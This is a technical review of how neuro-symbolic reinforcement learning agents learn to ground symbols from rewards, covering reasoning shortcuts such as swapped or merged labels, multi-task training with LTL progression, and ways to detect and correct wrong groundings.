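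Umili and colleagues conclude that symbols are easier to ground in harder tasks, because these have fewer shortcuts. If the aim is for the task's own symbols to have the right meaning, I would read the table differently. The high counts come mostly from symbols that the formula doesn't mention. F a ∧ F b has 54 fitting maps because it leaves three symbols unused, and each of these can take any of the three names, which gives 3³ = 27 combinations. Counting only the mentioned symbols, the averages are 2.5 for the four tasks without forbidden items and 3.75 for the four with them, so the order is reversed.

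They also point out that 27 is small compared with 3,125. But training doesn't pick a map at random, so this proportion is a poor guide to how often an agent learns a wrong one. In the running example, only two maps fit, and nothing in the task favors the correct one. If the starting weights don't favor any output name, the agent is as likely to learn to label a picture of the pickaxe "gem" as "pickaxe".

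The faster algorithm still begins with every map, and there are ten billion maps for ten symbols. If the time per map stayed the same, brute force would need about 40 years and the faster algorithm between one and three weeks. The stopping rules also assume that the machine eventually settles. In the patrol task, the machine loops forever, so the strings of a fitting map would never stop growing.

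Checking pairs of states avoids this second problem. For a given map, each pair consists of the true machine state and the state that the renamed trace would produce. The map fits if the two states in every reachable pair have the same reward. For the pickaxe-gem swap, the reachable pairs are (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5), and the rewards match in all six. The check always ends because a machine with six states has at most 36 pairs.

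Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of constraints allows only the intended map is coNP-complete, and that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case. Their proofs concern explicit constraints on names rather than automata, and hard cases may be rare in practice. Their solver analyzed benchmarks with up to 21 objects in about half a second each, although it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts.

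Most of their theory considers only one-to-one maps, but their experiments also measure how many shortcuts this leaves out. In one benchmark, a model has to learn the digits 0 to 4 from the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. There are no one-to-one shortcuts, but there are two when merges are allowed, one of which maps 2 to 3, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3. In another benchmark, with even and odd digits, allowing merges raises the number of shortcuts from 1 to 35. Requiring one-to-one maps removed every shortcut in only two of the eight benchmarks. An ordinary softmax classifier can give two objects the same name, so a designer who checks a task for a grounder should count merges too.

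### When a wrong name matters

If the agent will only do the task it trained on, a shortcut that can't be removed doesn't reduce its reward. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues make the same point about models used only to predict labels. The shortcut becomes a problem when someone reuses the symbols for another task.

Suppose an agent has learned the running example with the pickaxe and the gem swapped, and its designer then gives it the task "pickaxe, then gem, then door". The agent keeps its grounder, which labels the gem "pickaxe", so it goes to the gem first, then to the pickaxe and then to the door. Its machine marks the task as complete, but the agent receives no reward. Any task that treats the two items alike, such as "visit the pickaxe and the gem, then return to an empty cell", would not have exposed the error.

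A merge can stay hidden in the same way. An agent trained to avoid lava and cactus may label both "lava". It stays safe as long as both are forbidden. If the next task forbids only cactus, the grounder never outputs "cactus", so the machine registers no violation even when the agent is in a cactus. If the next task is to fetch a cactus while avoiding lava, the agent has no symbol for the cactus and has learned to avoid it.

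Marconato and colleagues use a driving example with higher stakes in both works. A car must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, so a model can label pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time. If an autonomous ambulance then reuses these concepts with a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it may drive on when there are people on the road. Even without this reuse, the model's explanations are wrong, because it reports a red light when it has stopped for a person.

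Swaps are easier to repair than merges. The swapped grounder distinguishes the pickaxe from the gem, so exchanging the two output names corrects it completely. After a merge, the grounder gives both objects the same output, so renaming cannot separate them. The grounder has to learn the distinction from new data.

### A swap in the offline experiment

The offline experiment in *Visual Reward Machines* tests these predictions on the task from the running example. Umili and colleagues trained the grounder on 32 of the 40 simulated episodes and tested it on the other 8. The grounder reached top accuracy on reward sequences but not on single images, which they attribute to the gem and pickaxe being interchangeable.

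This is exactly the pattern to expect when two maps fit the task. However, the published image accuracy is an average over all symbols, so it is consistent with a swap but can't confirm one. The average can also make a swap look minor. If an episode has 30 pictures, with one of the pickaxe and one of the gem, a complete swap mislabels only those two. The image accuracy is then 93%, even though two of the four objects always have the wrong name.

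The data were also far from complete. Umili and colleagues note that most possible traces never occur in this environment. Encouragingly, 32 episodes were still enough to predict the rewards of new ones, but half of the simulated episodes were successes, and an untrained agent would rarely succeed.

### When one object gets several names

All the counts so far assume that the grounder mislabels a given object the same way every time. Marconato and colleagues state this condition in their 2023 paper, where their formula counts only classifiers that give the same output for all inputs with the same true concepts. A neural network doesn't have to meet this condition. It can label a pickaxe one way on the left side of the grid and another way on the right, or label a rusty pickaxe differently from a shiny one.

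Whether such a split fits the rewards depends on the task. In the running example on a fixed grid with one pickaxe and one gem, every empty cell must be called "empty", for the same reason as before, so splitting adds no groundings and there are still two.

Many more groundings fit the task of visiting three items in any order. Suppose the grid has 25 cells, of which 21 are empty. The grounder can label the picture of the gem and each of the 21 pictures of empty cells "gem" or "empty" independently, so 3! × 2²² groundings fit, about 25 million instead of 24. These errors don't affect this task, but they would hurt performance on a later task that requires the gem. Similarly, in an avoidance task, the grounder can label each lava cell either "lava" or "cactus".

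Splits can also affect symbols that matter to the task. Suppose the agent trains in ten rooms, each with a pickaxe and gem that look different from those in the other rooms, and never visits two rooms in one episode. The grounder can then name the two objects correctly in some rooms and swap them in others. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groundings, whereas the formula gives two. Exchanging the two output names, which easily fixes an ordinary swap, would correct some rooms and spoil the rest.

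Mixing objects within episodes prevents inconsistent labels. If a room has two pickaxes and two gems, and the agent always combines the first pickaxe with the first gem and the second with the second, it can label one pair correctly and swap the labels in the other. One successful episode with the first pickaxe and the second gem rules this out, although the labels may still be swapped in both pairs. A trained policy tends to repeat the same route, so it may never produce that episode.

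A grounder might also split its probability between two names. Marconato and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that, for methods based on probabilistic logic, every mixture of fitting maps also fits, but a given model can't necessarily express every mixture. For instance, suppose the grounder in the running example gives both the pickaxe and the gem a probability of 0.5 for each of the two names. The recursion treats the two pictures as independent, so it assigns a probability of only 0.5 to their names being different. Every success then incurs a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore pushes the grounder to commit to one arrangement. It can become as confident in the swapped names as in the correct ones, so high confidence is not evidence that the names are right.

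In the avoidance task, however, the grounder can give lava and cactus any mixture of the two dangerous names without penalty, because the total probability of danger is still 1.

The counts are still useful even though splits are possible. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues report a theorem for methods such as probabilistic logic: if the identity is the only consistent map that fits, every model that fits the labels perfectly has learned the true concepts, even if it could have treated similar inputs differently. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so every version of an object has to appear in enough different episodes. "Gem, then door" meets the condition on maps, since only the identity fits among the 27 maps over its three symbols.

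## Training one shared classifier on many tasks

An agent that trains on several tasks with the same grounder has fewer ways to get its symbols wrong, because a wrong map survives training only if it leaves the rewards of every task unchanged.

The running example leaves two maps, the identity and the pickaxe-gem swap. Suppose the agent also trains on a second task in the same grid, where it must visit the gem and the door in either order, then go to the pickaxe, and never touch lava. This task has the same structure as the first but with the names rearranged, so on its own it also leaves two maps.

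| Task | Maps that fit |
| --- | --- |
| pickaxe and gem in either order, then door, never lava | identity, pickaxe-gem swap |
| gem and door in either order, then pickaxe, never lava | identity, gem-door swap |
| both tasks with one grounder | identity |

The trace "gem, door, pickaxe" completes the second task and earns a reward of 1. A grounder that swaps pickaxe and gem would label it "pickaxe, door, gem" and predict no reward. This wrong prediction reveals the swap, which the first task alone could not reveal.

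This works only if the grounder receives the same kinds of pictures in both tasks. Otherwise it could use the correct names in one task and swapped names in the other, as in the ten-room example.

### Which tasks help each other

A second task doesn't help the classifier tell two symbols apart if it has the same symmetry as the first. For example, if the second task were "pickaxe and gem in either order, then an empty cell", the classifier could still swap pickaxe and gem, however long the agent trained on both tasks.

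He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, tested good and bad pairs of tasks on handwritten digits. Their model had to learn the ten digits from the remainder when the sum of two digits is divided by k. Training with k = 2, 3 or 4 alone left all ten digits uncertain. Training with k = 2 and k = 3 together still left eight uncertain, because the two remainders carry the same information as the remainder after division by 6. The model can therefore exchange 0 with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8 and 3 with 9. Training with k = 3 and k = 4 together gives the same information as the remainder after division by 12. Because 12 is greater than any digit, only the correct solution remained.

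Training on two tasks can still leave a wrong map that is easy to miss. Marconato and colleagues return to the training set with only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If the model must also predict whether the first digit is larger, the wrong map described earlier fails, but another still fits: it reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. If the model predicts the product instead of the comparison, it can still exchange 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, because neither sums nor products depend on the order of the digits. Marconato and colleagues suggest this second pair of tasks and write that only the identity fits it, which is not quite right. Predicting the sum, the product and the comparison together does leave only the identity.

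A designer who can randomly generate thousands of tasks doesn't have to pick pairs by hand. A single task that requires all the symbols in a fixed order rules out every swap, and a large random set is likely to contain many such tasks. The agent then needs a policy that can follow any task in the set.

### Rewriting the formula as the agent progresses

The single-task agents gave their policy the machine-state belief. This doesn't carry over to many tasks, because state 3 of one machine has nothing to do with state 3 of another, and the machines differ in size. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, give the policy the part of the formula that the agent still has to satisfy. They obtain it with LTL progression, an older procedure that rewrites the formula after every step according to the symbol that held:

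- a symbol becomes "true" if it holds now and "false" if it doesn't;
- "not" and "and" stay in place, and the procedure rewrites the parts inside them;
- X φ ("next") becomes φ;
- φ U ψ becomes (ψ rewritten) ∨ ((φ rewritten) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

Under the last rule, "φ until ψ" holds at the current step if ψ holds at that step, or if φ holds at that step and "φ until ψ" holds at the next one.

The task "gem, then door, without touching lava on the way" is written as ¬lava U (gem ∧ (¬lava U door)). The formula stays the same when the robot steps on an empty cell. It simplifies to ¬lava U door when the robot reaches the gem, and then becomes "true" when the robot reaches the door. If the robot touches lava along the way, the formula becomes "false" and stays false.

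The remaining formula takes the place of the machine state. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy that depends only on the current observation and the remaining formula can achieve the same expected discounted return as one that depends on the whole history of the episode. Their agent uses the true labels, and they call learning the labeling function an important open question. Much of the field still assumes that the labels are known, as Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) do for robot arms and drones in *PlatoLTL*.

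### The four modules

Pannacci and colleagues replace the true labels in this design with a grounder. Their agent has four neural networks:

- the grounder, which turns the picture into a probability for each symbol;
- an image network, which turns the same picture into features for the policy;
- a formula encoder, which turns the remaining formula into a vector;
- the policy network, which receives the image features and the formula vector and outputs action probabilities and an estimate of the return.

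At each step, the agent takes the grounder's most likely symbol, rewrites the formula with it, encodes the result and chooses an action. The reinforcement learning loss trains the image network and the policy. A separate loss trains the grounder, as in the single-task method.

The formula encoder is a graph neural network that works on the formula's tree of operators and symbols. Each node starts with a vector for its operator or symbol and repeatedly updates it by combining it with its children's vectors. After several rounds, the vector at the root represents the whole formula. The network uses separate weights for an operator's left and right children, so it can distinguish "a until b" from "b until a".

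Progression needs a definite symbol, so the policy can't use the grounder's uncertainty. One misread picture can leave it with the wrong formula for the rest of the episode. If the grounder mistakes an empty cell for the gem in the task above, the formula shrinks to ¬lava U door, and the robot goes to the door without having reached the gem. Li and colleagues described this rounding problem for noisy detectors. It matters less as the grounder improves, but early in training the policy often works from the wrong formula.

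### Sparse rewards from many tasks

Choosing the most likely symbol provides no gradient, so it can't be used to train the grounder. Pannacci and colleagues therefore build a second tracker for each task, the differentiable machine from the single-task method. Each training formula has its own fixed matrices, and all the machines share one grounder. For each stored episode, the system loads the machine for that episode's task and trains the grounder as before.

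As in the running example, the reward is 1 for success, −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and a nonzero reward ends the episode. The agent gets 1 when the automaton reaches an accepting state, and −1 when it reaches a state from which no accepting state is reachable. The tasks have to be co-safe, meaning that a finite trace is enough to establish any success. G ¬lava isn't co-safe, because no finite trace can rule out the agent touching lava later. The avoidance tasks therefore use "until", so the agent only has to avoid something until it has finished.

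The single-task agents learned little under this kind of sparse reward. Pannacci and colleagues credit the variety of tasks for the better results here. Variety rules out wrong maps, and it probably also helps because some of the random tasks are very short. If the task is only "reach the apple", an agent can succeed by luck, and the reward shows that the last picture contains the apple and the earlier ones don't. In their grid world, a task without forbidden items has one to four sequences of one to five steps each. If the generator draws both numbers uniformly, one task in twenty has a single step.

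In the avoidance tasks, failures are just as informative. Each formula forbids one symbol, such as lava in the running example, so the last picture of a failed episode must show it. This holds however long the task is. The forbidden symbol can differ between formulas, so over many tasks, failures alone can provide labels for every kind of object.

The filter described earlier, which drops most episodes without a reward, fits this scheme. It keeps the unrewarded episodes in which the rewritten formula reached "true" or "false", because the grounder must have misread at least one picture in them. In the example above, the misread gem followed by a correctly read door would produce such an episode. In the other unrewarded episodes, the grounder's symbols already agree with the outcome, so training on them would mostly add computation.

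### A formula encoder that learned without pictures

Vaezipoor and colleagues pretrain the formula encoder in a toy environment called LTLBootcamp, which has one state and no pictures. Each action makes one symbol true, and the agent has to turn the formula into "true" in as few steps as possible. The encoder can learn there that "gem, then door" calls for the gem first, but it can't learn what a gem looks like.

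Pannacci and colleagues ran this pretraining for 10 million frames (environment steps). They compared three agents in the grid world, all with the true labels: one without pretraining, one that continued to train the pretrained encoder, and one that froze it. Both pretrained versions learned much faster. In the avoidance tasks, they were close to their final performance within 5 million frames, whereas some runs without pretraining had not converged after 20 million.

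The frozen encoder did best. Pannacci and colleagues suspect that, without freezing, gradients from the untrained policy partly destroy what the encoder has learned. They also found that freezing helped most when the agent had to learn its symbols, and explain that a fixed encoder steadies training while the grounder is still unreliable.

### The earlier approach, without readable symbols

Only one earlier method combined many tasks with unknown symbols. *Encoding formulas as deep networks* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) trains a small recurrent network for every symbol and every operator, and connects copies of them in the shape of the formula's tree. The formula "eventually gem, and always factory" uses five networks, one each for "and", "eventually", "always", "gem" and "factory". All five receive features of the robot's surroundings. At each step, every network passes information about its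 previous state to its children and about its new state to its parent, and the state at the root determines the action. A new formula only requires rearranging the same networks.

Kuo and colleagues don't specify what a gem is when training the "gem" network. They expect it to learn the meaning because the same network has to work in every formula that mentions gems. This resembles the argument about shared maps, but the result is much harder to check because the network outputs a vector of numbers that only neighboring networks use, rather than a probability that the robot is at a gem. Umili and colleagues object that the representation is uninterpretable and that the method helps only when there are many tasks.

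Kuo and colleagues tested their agent in two domains. In the first, the agent outputs symbols directly, so it doesn't have to learn what they refer to. The second, called Craft, is a small Minecraft-like grid.

| Craft formulas | Kuo and colleagues | Agent that never sees the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| seen in training | 73% | 43% |
| new, 1 to 10 elements | 67% | 48% |
| new, 10 to 15 elements | 52% | 38% |
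| new, 15 to 20 elements | 57% | 31% |

The percentages are the share of formulas the agent executed without error. An agent that ignores its instructions already gets nearly half of the shorter formulas right, so 67% is less impressive than it sounds. The agent also received the distance to the object that a symbol refers to, which gives it part of the grounding. Performance did improve with more training formulas, though. In the symbol domain, accuracy on new formulas rose from 65% with 1,000 training formulas to 90% with 10,000.

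### Results in the grid world

Pannacci and colleagues compared their method with this earlier one and with LTL2Action, which has the true labels. All three trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard on-policy algorithm.

The grid has 7 × 7 cells and five kinds of items (pickaxe, lava, door, apple and egg), each on two cells. Unlike in the 2024 grid, the layout changes at random in every episode. But the robot's cell is always in the center of the 56 × 56 image, so the information the grounder needs is in the same 8 × 8 pixels each time, and it only has to tell a few small icons apart.

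The agents trained on a fixed set of 10,000 formulas. The tests used formulas like those in training, formulas with longer sequences, and formulas with more sequences side by side. For the tasks without forbidden items, sequences grew from at most 5 steps to 15, and the number of sequences from at most 4 to 12. The avoidance tasks were shorter. They had one or two sequences of up to three steps in training, and five steps or three sequences in the harder tests. The agents got no further training on the test formulas.

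The table gives the average total return over 5 seeds with 1,000 episodes each. This average equals the share of successes minus the share of violations.

| Grid-world test | Learned symbols | Kuo and colleagues' method | True labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No forbidden items, as in training | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| No forbidden items, longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| No forbidden items, more sequences | 1.000 | 0.842 | 1.000 |
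| Avoidance, as in training | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| Avoidance, longer sequences | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| Avoidance, more sequences | 0.962 | −0.012 | 0.964 |

Having to learn the symbols cost the agent almost nothing. Its slight lead over the true labels on longer avoidance tasks is probably chance.

The agent was also about as fast as the one with true labels. On training-like tasks without forbidden items, its discounted return was 0.488, compared with 0.486 for the agent with true labels and 0.170 for the older method. At the discount factor of 0.94, a return of 0.488 corresponds to finishing in roughly 12 steps, and 0.170 to roughly 28.

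The large gap to the older method has several possible causes. Kuo and colleagues originally gave small rewards for every correct step and started with short formulas, while Pannacci and colleagues leave both techniques to future work. The older method also has to remember its own progress, because it doesn't rewrite the formula. Vaezipoor and colleagues measured the benefit of this rewriting, called progression, when the labels are known. In their avoidance tasks, an agent with a recurrent formula encoder scored 0.89 with progression, and a recurrent agent that had to track its own progress scored 0.32. Much of the advantage may therefore come from progression, although only an agent with explicit symbols can use it.

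### Whether the grounder learned the right names

This study reports the grounder's accuracy on individual pictures, which the single-task studies of 2024 and 2026 do not. In the grid world, the grounder consistently converged within 1 million frames, or 5% of a full training run. It converged faster and more reliably in the avoidance tasks, which Pannacci and colleagues attribute to the negative rewards.

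An average over pictures can hide errors on rare symbols. Only 10 of the 49 cells contain an item, so a grounder that always answered "nothing here" would be right on about 80% of cells. The returns provide a second check, which is stricter here than in the single-task experiments. In those experiments, a policy could learn to work with swapped names because the belief served only as the policy's own memory. Here, the names in the formula determine the reward, and the formula must change at the right moment. If the grounder labeled the egg "apple" in the task "egg, then door", the egg would remain the formula's next goal even after the agent reached it. The policy has no other memory, so it would have no signal to send the agent to the door. An agent with such a swap could hardly finish 99.9% of the new 15-step sequences.

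It is less clear how much of this success is due to training on many tasks. Pannacci and colleagues changed the learning algorithm, the observations and the amount of training, as well as the number of tasks, from the earlier single-task experiments. Running the same agent on one difficult task with sparse rewards would help separate these effects, but they don't report doing this.

### FlatWorld and the avoidance failure

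FlatWorld is a continuous plane with colored circular zones in random places. The agent sees an image and controls its own velocity, and each symbol means that the agent is inside a zone of a particular color. The training tasks are much shorter than in the grid world. Each is a single sequence of up to three steps, or up to two in avoidance tasks, which include forbidden zones.

| FlatWorld test | Learned symbols | Kuo and colleagues' method | True labels |
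| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No forbidden zones, as in training | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| No forbidden zones, longer sequences | 0.991 | 0.805 | 0.998 |
| No forbidden zones, more sequences | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
| Avoidance, as in training | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |
| Avoidance, longer sequences | −0.207 | −0.250 | −0.175 |
| Avoidance, more sequences | −0.185 | −0.299 | −0.152 |

In the tasks without forbidden zones, the grounder passes 95% accuracy but doesn't reach 100%, because it is hard to see whether the agent is just inside or just outside a zone. These mistakes often do little harm, since the next picture from deeper inside the zone may be clear. With two sequences at once, though, the gap to true labels grows to about 0.05.

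In the avoidance tasks, every policy fails, including the one with true labels, but the grounder again exceeds 95% accuracy. An agent can therefore learn what its symbols refer to without learning to do the task. Similarly, the single-task agents could earn high rewards with no guarantee that their symbols were right.

This makes sense because the rewards label the pictures, and an agent that keeps running into forbidden zones gets a reliable label each time. The discounted returns show that the agents weren't just staying out of every zone. With learned symbols, the total return on training-like tasks was −0.008 and the discounted return was −0.059, whereas an agent that never finished or violated a task would score zero on both. These two returns are possible together only if at least 5% of the episodes ended in success and at least 5% in violation, with the violations coming sooner on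 average.

The symbols can't be the main obstacle, since the true labels didn't help. Vaezipoor and colleagues trained agents on a reduced set of avoidance tasks in a similar continuous world, and the agents solved almost all of the tasks. Those agents received distance readings to the zones instead of images, so the difficulty may be learning precise control from pixels.

### What the method still requires

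Every symbol in these experiments means that the agent is at a certain place. Pannacci and colleagues suggest next trying noisy observations and symbols that go beyond the agent's location. A symbol such as "the light is red" or "the box is open" could be true anywhere on the map, so the grounder would first have to find the relevant part of the picture.

The method also relies on the one-symbol assumption, so Pannacci and colleagues kept the FlatWorld zones from overlapping. Kuo and colleagues' networks don't need the assumption because they never predict symbols explicitly.

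Translating formulas into automata was too slow to do during training, so the training set is fixed at 10,000 formulas with automata computed in advance. The finished agent needs only progression, so it can handle formulas whose automata would be too large to build. Pannacci and colleagues suggest training the grounder with fuzzy evaluation of the formula instead, as Andreoni and colleagues do. That looks more feasible here than for the single-task agents, whose policies need the machine-state belief. The fuzzy value would still have to distinguish a task the agent has failed from one it hasn't finished yet.

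The rewards may be the hardest requirement to meet outside a simulator. Training involves thousands of formulas, and something has to determine the exact step at which the agent satisfied or violated each one. A simulator does this with the true labels, which the agent lacks. A person could judge a few hundred real episodes of "reach the apple", but could hardly judge the 20 million frames of a full training run.

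## Detecting and removing wrong groundings

Training on several tasks removes wrong groundings only if the tasks break each other's symmetries, and an agent may have just one task. Someone should therefore check the agent's symbols before anyone relies on them. The most direct way is to label some pictures by hand and compare the labels with the grounder's output.

### Accuracy when most pictures are empty

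Suppose the agent trains in ten rooms like the running example's grid world, and a person labels 2,000 of its pictures. The agent mostly crosses empty cells, so 1,800 pictures show an empty cell, and the pickaxe, gem, door and lava appear in 50 each. The next table gives the scores of four faulty grounders.

| Grounder | All pictures | Average over symbols | After the best renaming | Unused names |
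| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| swaps "pickaxe" and "gem" everywhere | 95% | 60% | 100% | 0 |
| swaps them in five of the ten rooms | 97.5% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| calls both of them "gem" | 97.5% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| calls everything "empty" | 90% | 20% | 20% | 4 |

The grounder that has learned nothing still gets 90% of the pictures right, and the complete swap gets 95% right although it misnames every pickaxe and every gem. Averaging the accuracies of the five symbols gives rare symbols the same weight as "empty", which lowers the swap's score to 60%.

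A confusion matrix shows which symbols the grounder mistakes for which others. It has a row for each true symbol and a column for each name the grounder can output, and each cell counts pictures. For the complete swap, all 50 pickaxes are in the "gem" column and all 50 gems are in the "pickaxe" column. For the grounder that swaps in only five rooms, both rows split 25 to 25, which looks like guessing. A separate matrix for each room would show that the grounder isn't guessing, because it consistently swaps the names in those five rooms and gets them right in the others.

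Pannacci and colleagues report their grounder's accuracy as a single number, so its remaining errors in FlatWorld could be spread across all zones or concentrated on one color.

A symbol can also be hard to learn for reasons other than rarity. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues describe an example by Tsamoura and co-workers in which a model sees images of two digits and is trained on the larger digit as the answer. If the answer is 0, both digits must be 0, so the answer fully labels both images. But if all digits are equally common, 0 is the answer for only 1% of pairs, while 9 is the answer for 19%, and the model learns 9 more easily. If all answers are equally common, 0 becomes the easier digit. Similarly, the grid world's rewards make lava easier to learn than the door.

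Labeling 2,000 pictures is a lot of work, and most of it goes into empty cells. A person would have to label about 400 random pictures to see ten gems. Inspecting ten pictures for each name the grounder outputs, or 50 in all, takes less work and would expose the complete swap. This check could still miss gems that the grounder calls "empty", because they would be rare among the real empty cells.

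### Renaming the outputs and counting unused names

To check whether a grounder has only mixed up its names, one can score every one-to-one renaming of its outputs (120 for five symbols) and keep the best. The complete swap reaches 100% this way, so that grounder distinguishes all five symbols. The other three grounders don't improve. The score after renaming should always appear next to the ordinary score, since a grounder with every name wrong could reach 100% after renaming.

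Marconato and colleagues note that some earlier work used such matching to recover what a model had learned. The matching needs some labeled pictures, and it is safer to choose the renaming on one set of them and score it on another.

Renaming can disturb a trained policy. An agent with the swap has learned that a belief in state 2 means it has the pickaxe and needs the gem. After the correction, the same situation produces a belief in state 1, so the agent would go back to the pickaxe. Exchanging these two entries before passing the belief to the policy fixes this without retraining.

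The last column of the table is the basis of a measure called concept collapse, which the overview also describes. If m is the number of true symbols in the data and p is the number of names the grounder uses at least once, then

collapse = 1 − p/m

The grounder that labels both items "gem" has a collapse of 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, and the one that labels everything "empty" has a collapse of 0.8. The measure can't detect a swap, which has zero collapse, and it can also miss merges. If the grounder that labels both items "gem" also labels a single empty cell "pickaxe", it uses all five names and its collapse is zero.

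A designer could monitor collapse during training without labels, because the formula uses only the grounder's outputs and the knowledge that all m symbols occur in the pictures. Marconato and colleagues nevertheless classify it as a measure that requires labels.

### A new formula as a test

Another test uses a formula that treats the suspicious symbols differently. The designer freezes the grounder, connects it to the machine for "pickaxe, then gem, then door", and compares the predicted rewards with the true ones. This requires someone to judge whether each episode satisfied the new formula, but not to label individual pictures.

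The episodes must be able to reveal the error:

| Order of visits | True outcome | Prediction with the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pickaxe, gem, door | success | no success |
| gem, pickaxe, door | no success | success |
| pickaxe, gem, pickaxe, door | success | success |
| gem, door | no success | no success |

Only the first two orders expose the swap. An agent with the swap would still score perfectly on hundreds of episodes like the last one, so the designer should choose the routes or at least check what they contain.

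Comparing predicted and true rewards is better than measuring the agent's return on the new task, because a policy trained on one task may fail at another even if its symbols are grounded perfectly.

### Why rewards cannot replace these tests

The return is a poor test of grounding because an agent can ground its symbols well and have a bad policy, as in FlatWorld, or swap symbols and still have a good policy.

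Accuracy at predicting rewards cannot reveal an unremovable shortcut, even though it seems a more direct test because it doesn't involve the policy. By definition, such a shortcut predicts every reward correctly, even on new episodes of the same task.

Experiments on static tasks, which have no time dimension, show that a model can perform a task almost perfectly while misidentifying nearly all the symbols. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained models to add two handwritten digits, using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Eight pairs contained only even digits and eight only odd digits, chosen so that a model could get the sums right while reading even digits as odd and odd digits as even. One model reached an F1 score of 99.3% on the sums and 0.2% on the digits. Random guessing would get about 10% on the digits, so a score near zero suggests that the model distinguished the digits to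 some extent but gave them the wrong names.

### What a remedy has to do

An unsupervised term in the training loss, such as a penalty for leaving some outputs unused, can at most prevent merges. It never refers to a symbol by name, so exchanging two outputs doesn't change its value. If the exchange also leaves the rewards unchanged, the total loss is the same for the correct grounding and the swapped one. Ruling out the swap then requires information that distinguishes the two names, such as a label or another task.

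The next table applies this to the three tasks over five symbols whose fitting maps were counted earlier. The last two columns give the smallest number of objects a person must label to rule out every map except the correct one, assuming the grounder names each object consistently.

| Task | Maps that fit | Maps left if merges are impossible | Labels needed | Labels needed if merges are impossible |
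| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pickaxe and gem in either order, then door, never lava | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| pickaxe, lava and door in any order | 24 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| never lava or cactus | 108 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

One labeled pickaxe is enough for the running example. In the second task, labels for two of the three items determine the third, but the gem and the empty cell each need a label because the grounder may map both to "empty". Preventing merges reduces the number of labels needed by one in the second task and by two in the avoidance task, so labeling and preventing merges work best together.

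The 2023 digit experiments support this. Marconato and colleagues combined three remedies with three systems. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all digit pairs that explain a sum, much as the matrix layer adds up traces. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic. Semantic Loss predicts the sum with a separate neural layer and penalizes digit predictions inconsistent with that sum. Each table cell gives the F1 score for the sums, then for the digits, in percent, averaged over ten runs.

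| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| digit labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| reconstruction and labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| entropy and labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
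| all three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

No remedy worked on its own for any of the systems. Combining entropy and labels fixed Logic Tensor Networks and nearly fixed DeepProbLog. Semantic Loss performed poorly throughout, which the researchers attribute to the flexibility of its extra layer. Training on additional tasks worked better in a related experiment, where learning sums and products jointly raised DeepProbLog's digit score to 99.8%, from 0.0% with sums alone.

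### A few labeled pictures

The simplest way to use labels is to add a term −ln p_j(s) to the loss for every picture s with a known symbol j. In theory, this removes every map that disagrees with a label, but in the digit experiment, labels alone left DeepProbLog at 0.1%. Presumably the labels covered only some of the digits, since an ordinary classifier easily learns handwritten digits from a fully labeled set. A flexible network can also memorize a few labeled pictures without changing the symbols it assigns to the others.

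Prototypes make each label count for more. The network turns every picture into a vector, and the average vector of a symbol's labeled pictures becomes its prototype, c_j. A new picture x with vector f(x) then gets the probabilities

p_j(x) = exp(−‖f(x) − c_j‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖f(x) − c_k‖²)

so a picture takes the name of whichever prototype it resembles most. According to the 2026 overview, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that one labeled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as full labeling, provided that the concepts form separate clusters in the vector space.

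*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) uses one labeled picture per concept and slightly altered copies of it. For each training example, its system, Soft-PNet, collects digit assignments that fit the known answer, weights them by their similarity to the prototypes, and trains the network toward the weighted average. This average resembles the soft labels that the matrix layer derives from rewards, except that the prototypes now influence which digit assignments get the most weight.

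They tested it on sums of even or odd digit pairs and on 4 × 4 Sudoku boards with handwritten digits, labeled only as valid or invalid. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

| Method | Labels per digit | Digits, sums task | Sums | Digits, Sudoku | Boards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| earlier search without prototypes | 0 | 27% | 5% | 32% | 76% |
| prototypes with a task-specific loss | 1 | 85% | 74% | 99% | 91% |
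| Soft-PNet | 1 | 96% | 93% | 99% | 90% |

The test sums mix even and odd digits, which never happens in training, so here wrong digits do lead to wrong sums.

Sudoku is a good test of whether labels can correct swapped symbols, because its rules treat all four digits alike, so any of the 24 ways to name them leaves every board's validity unchanged. A model that learned to tell the digits apart but named them at random would average 25% accuracy, close to the 32% that the method reaches without labels. One label per digit raises accuracy to 99%.

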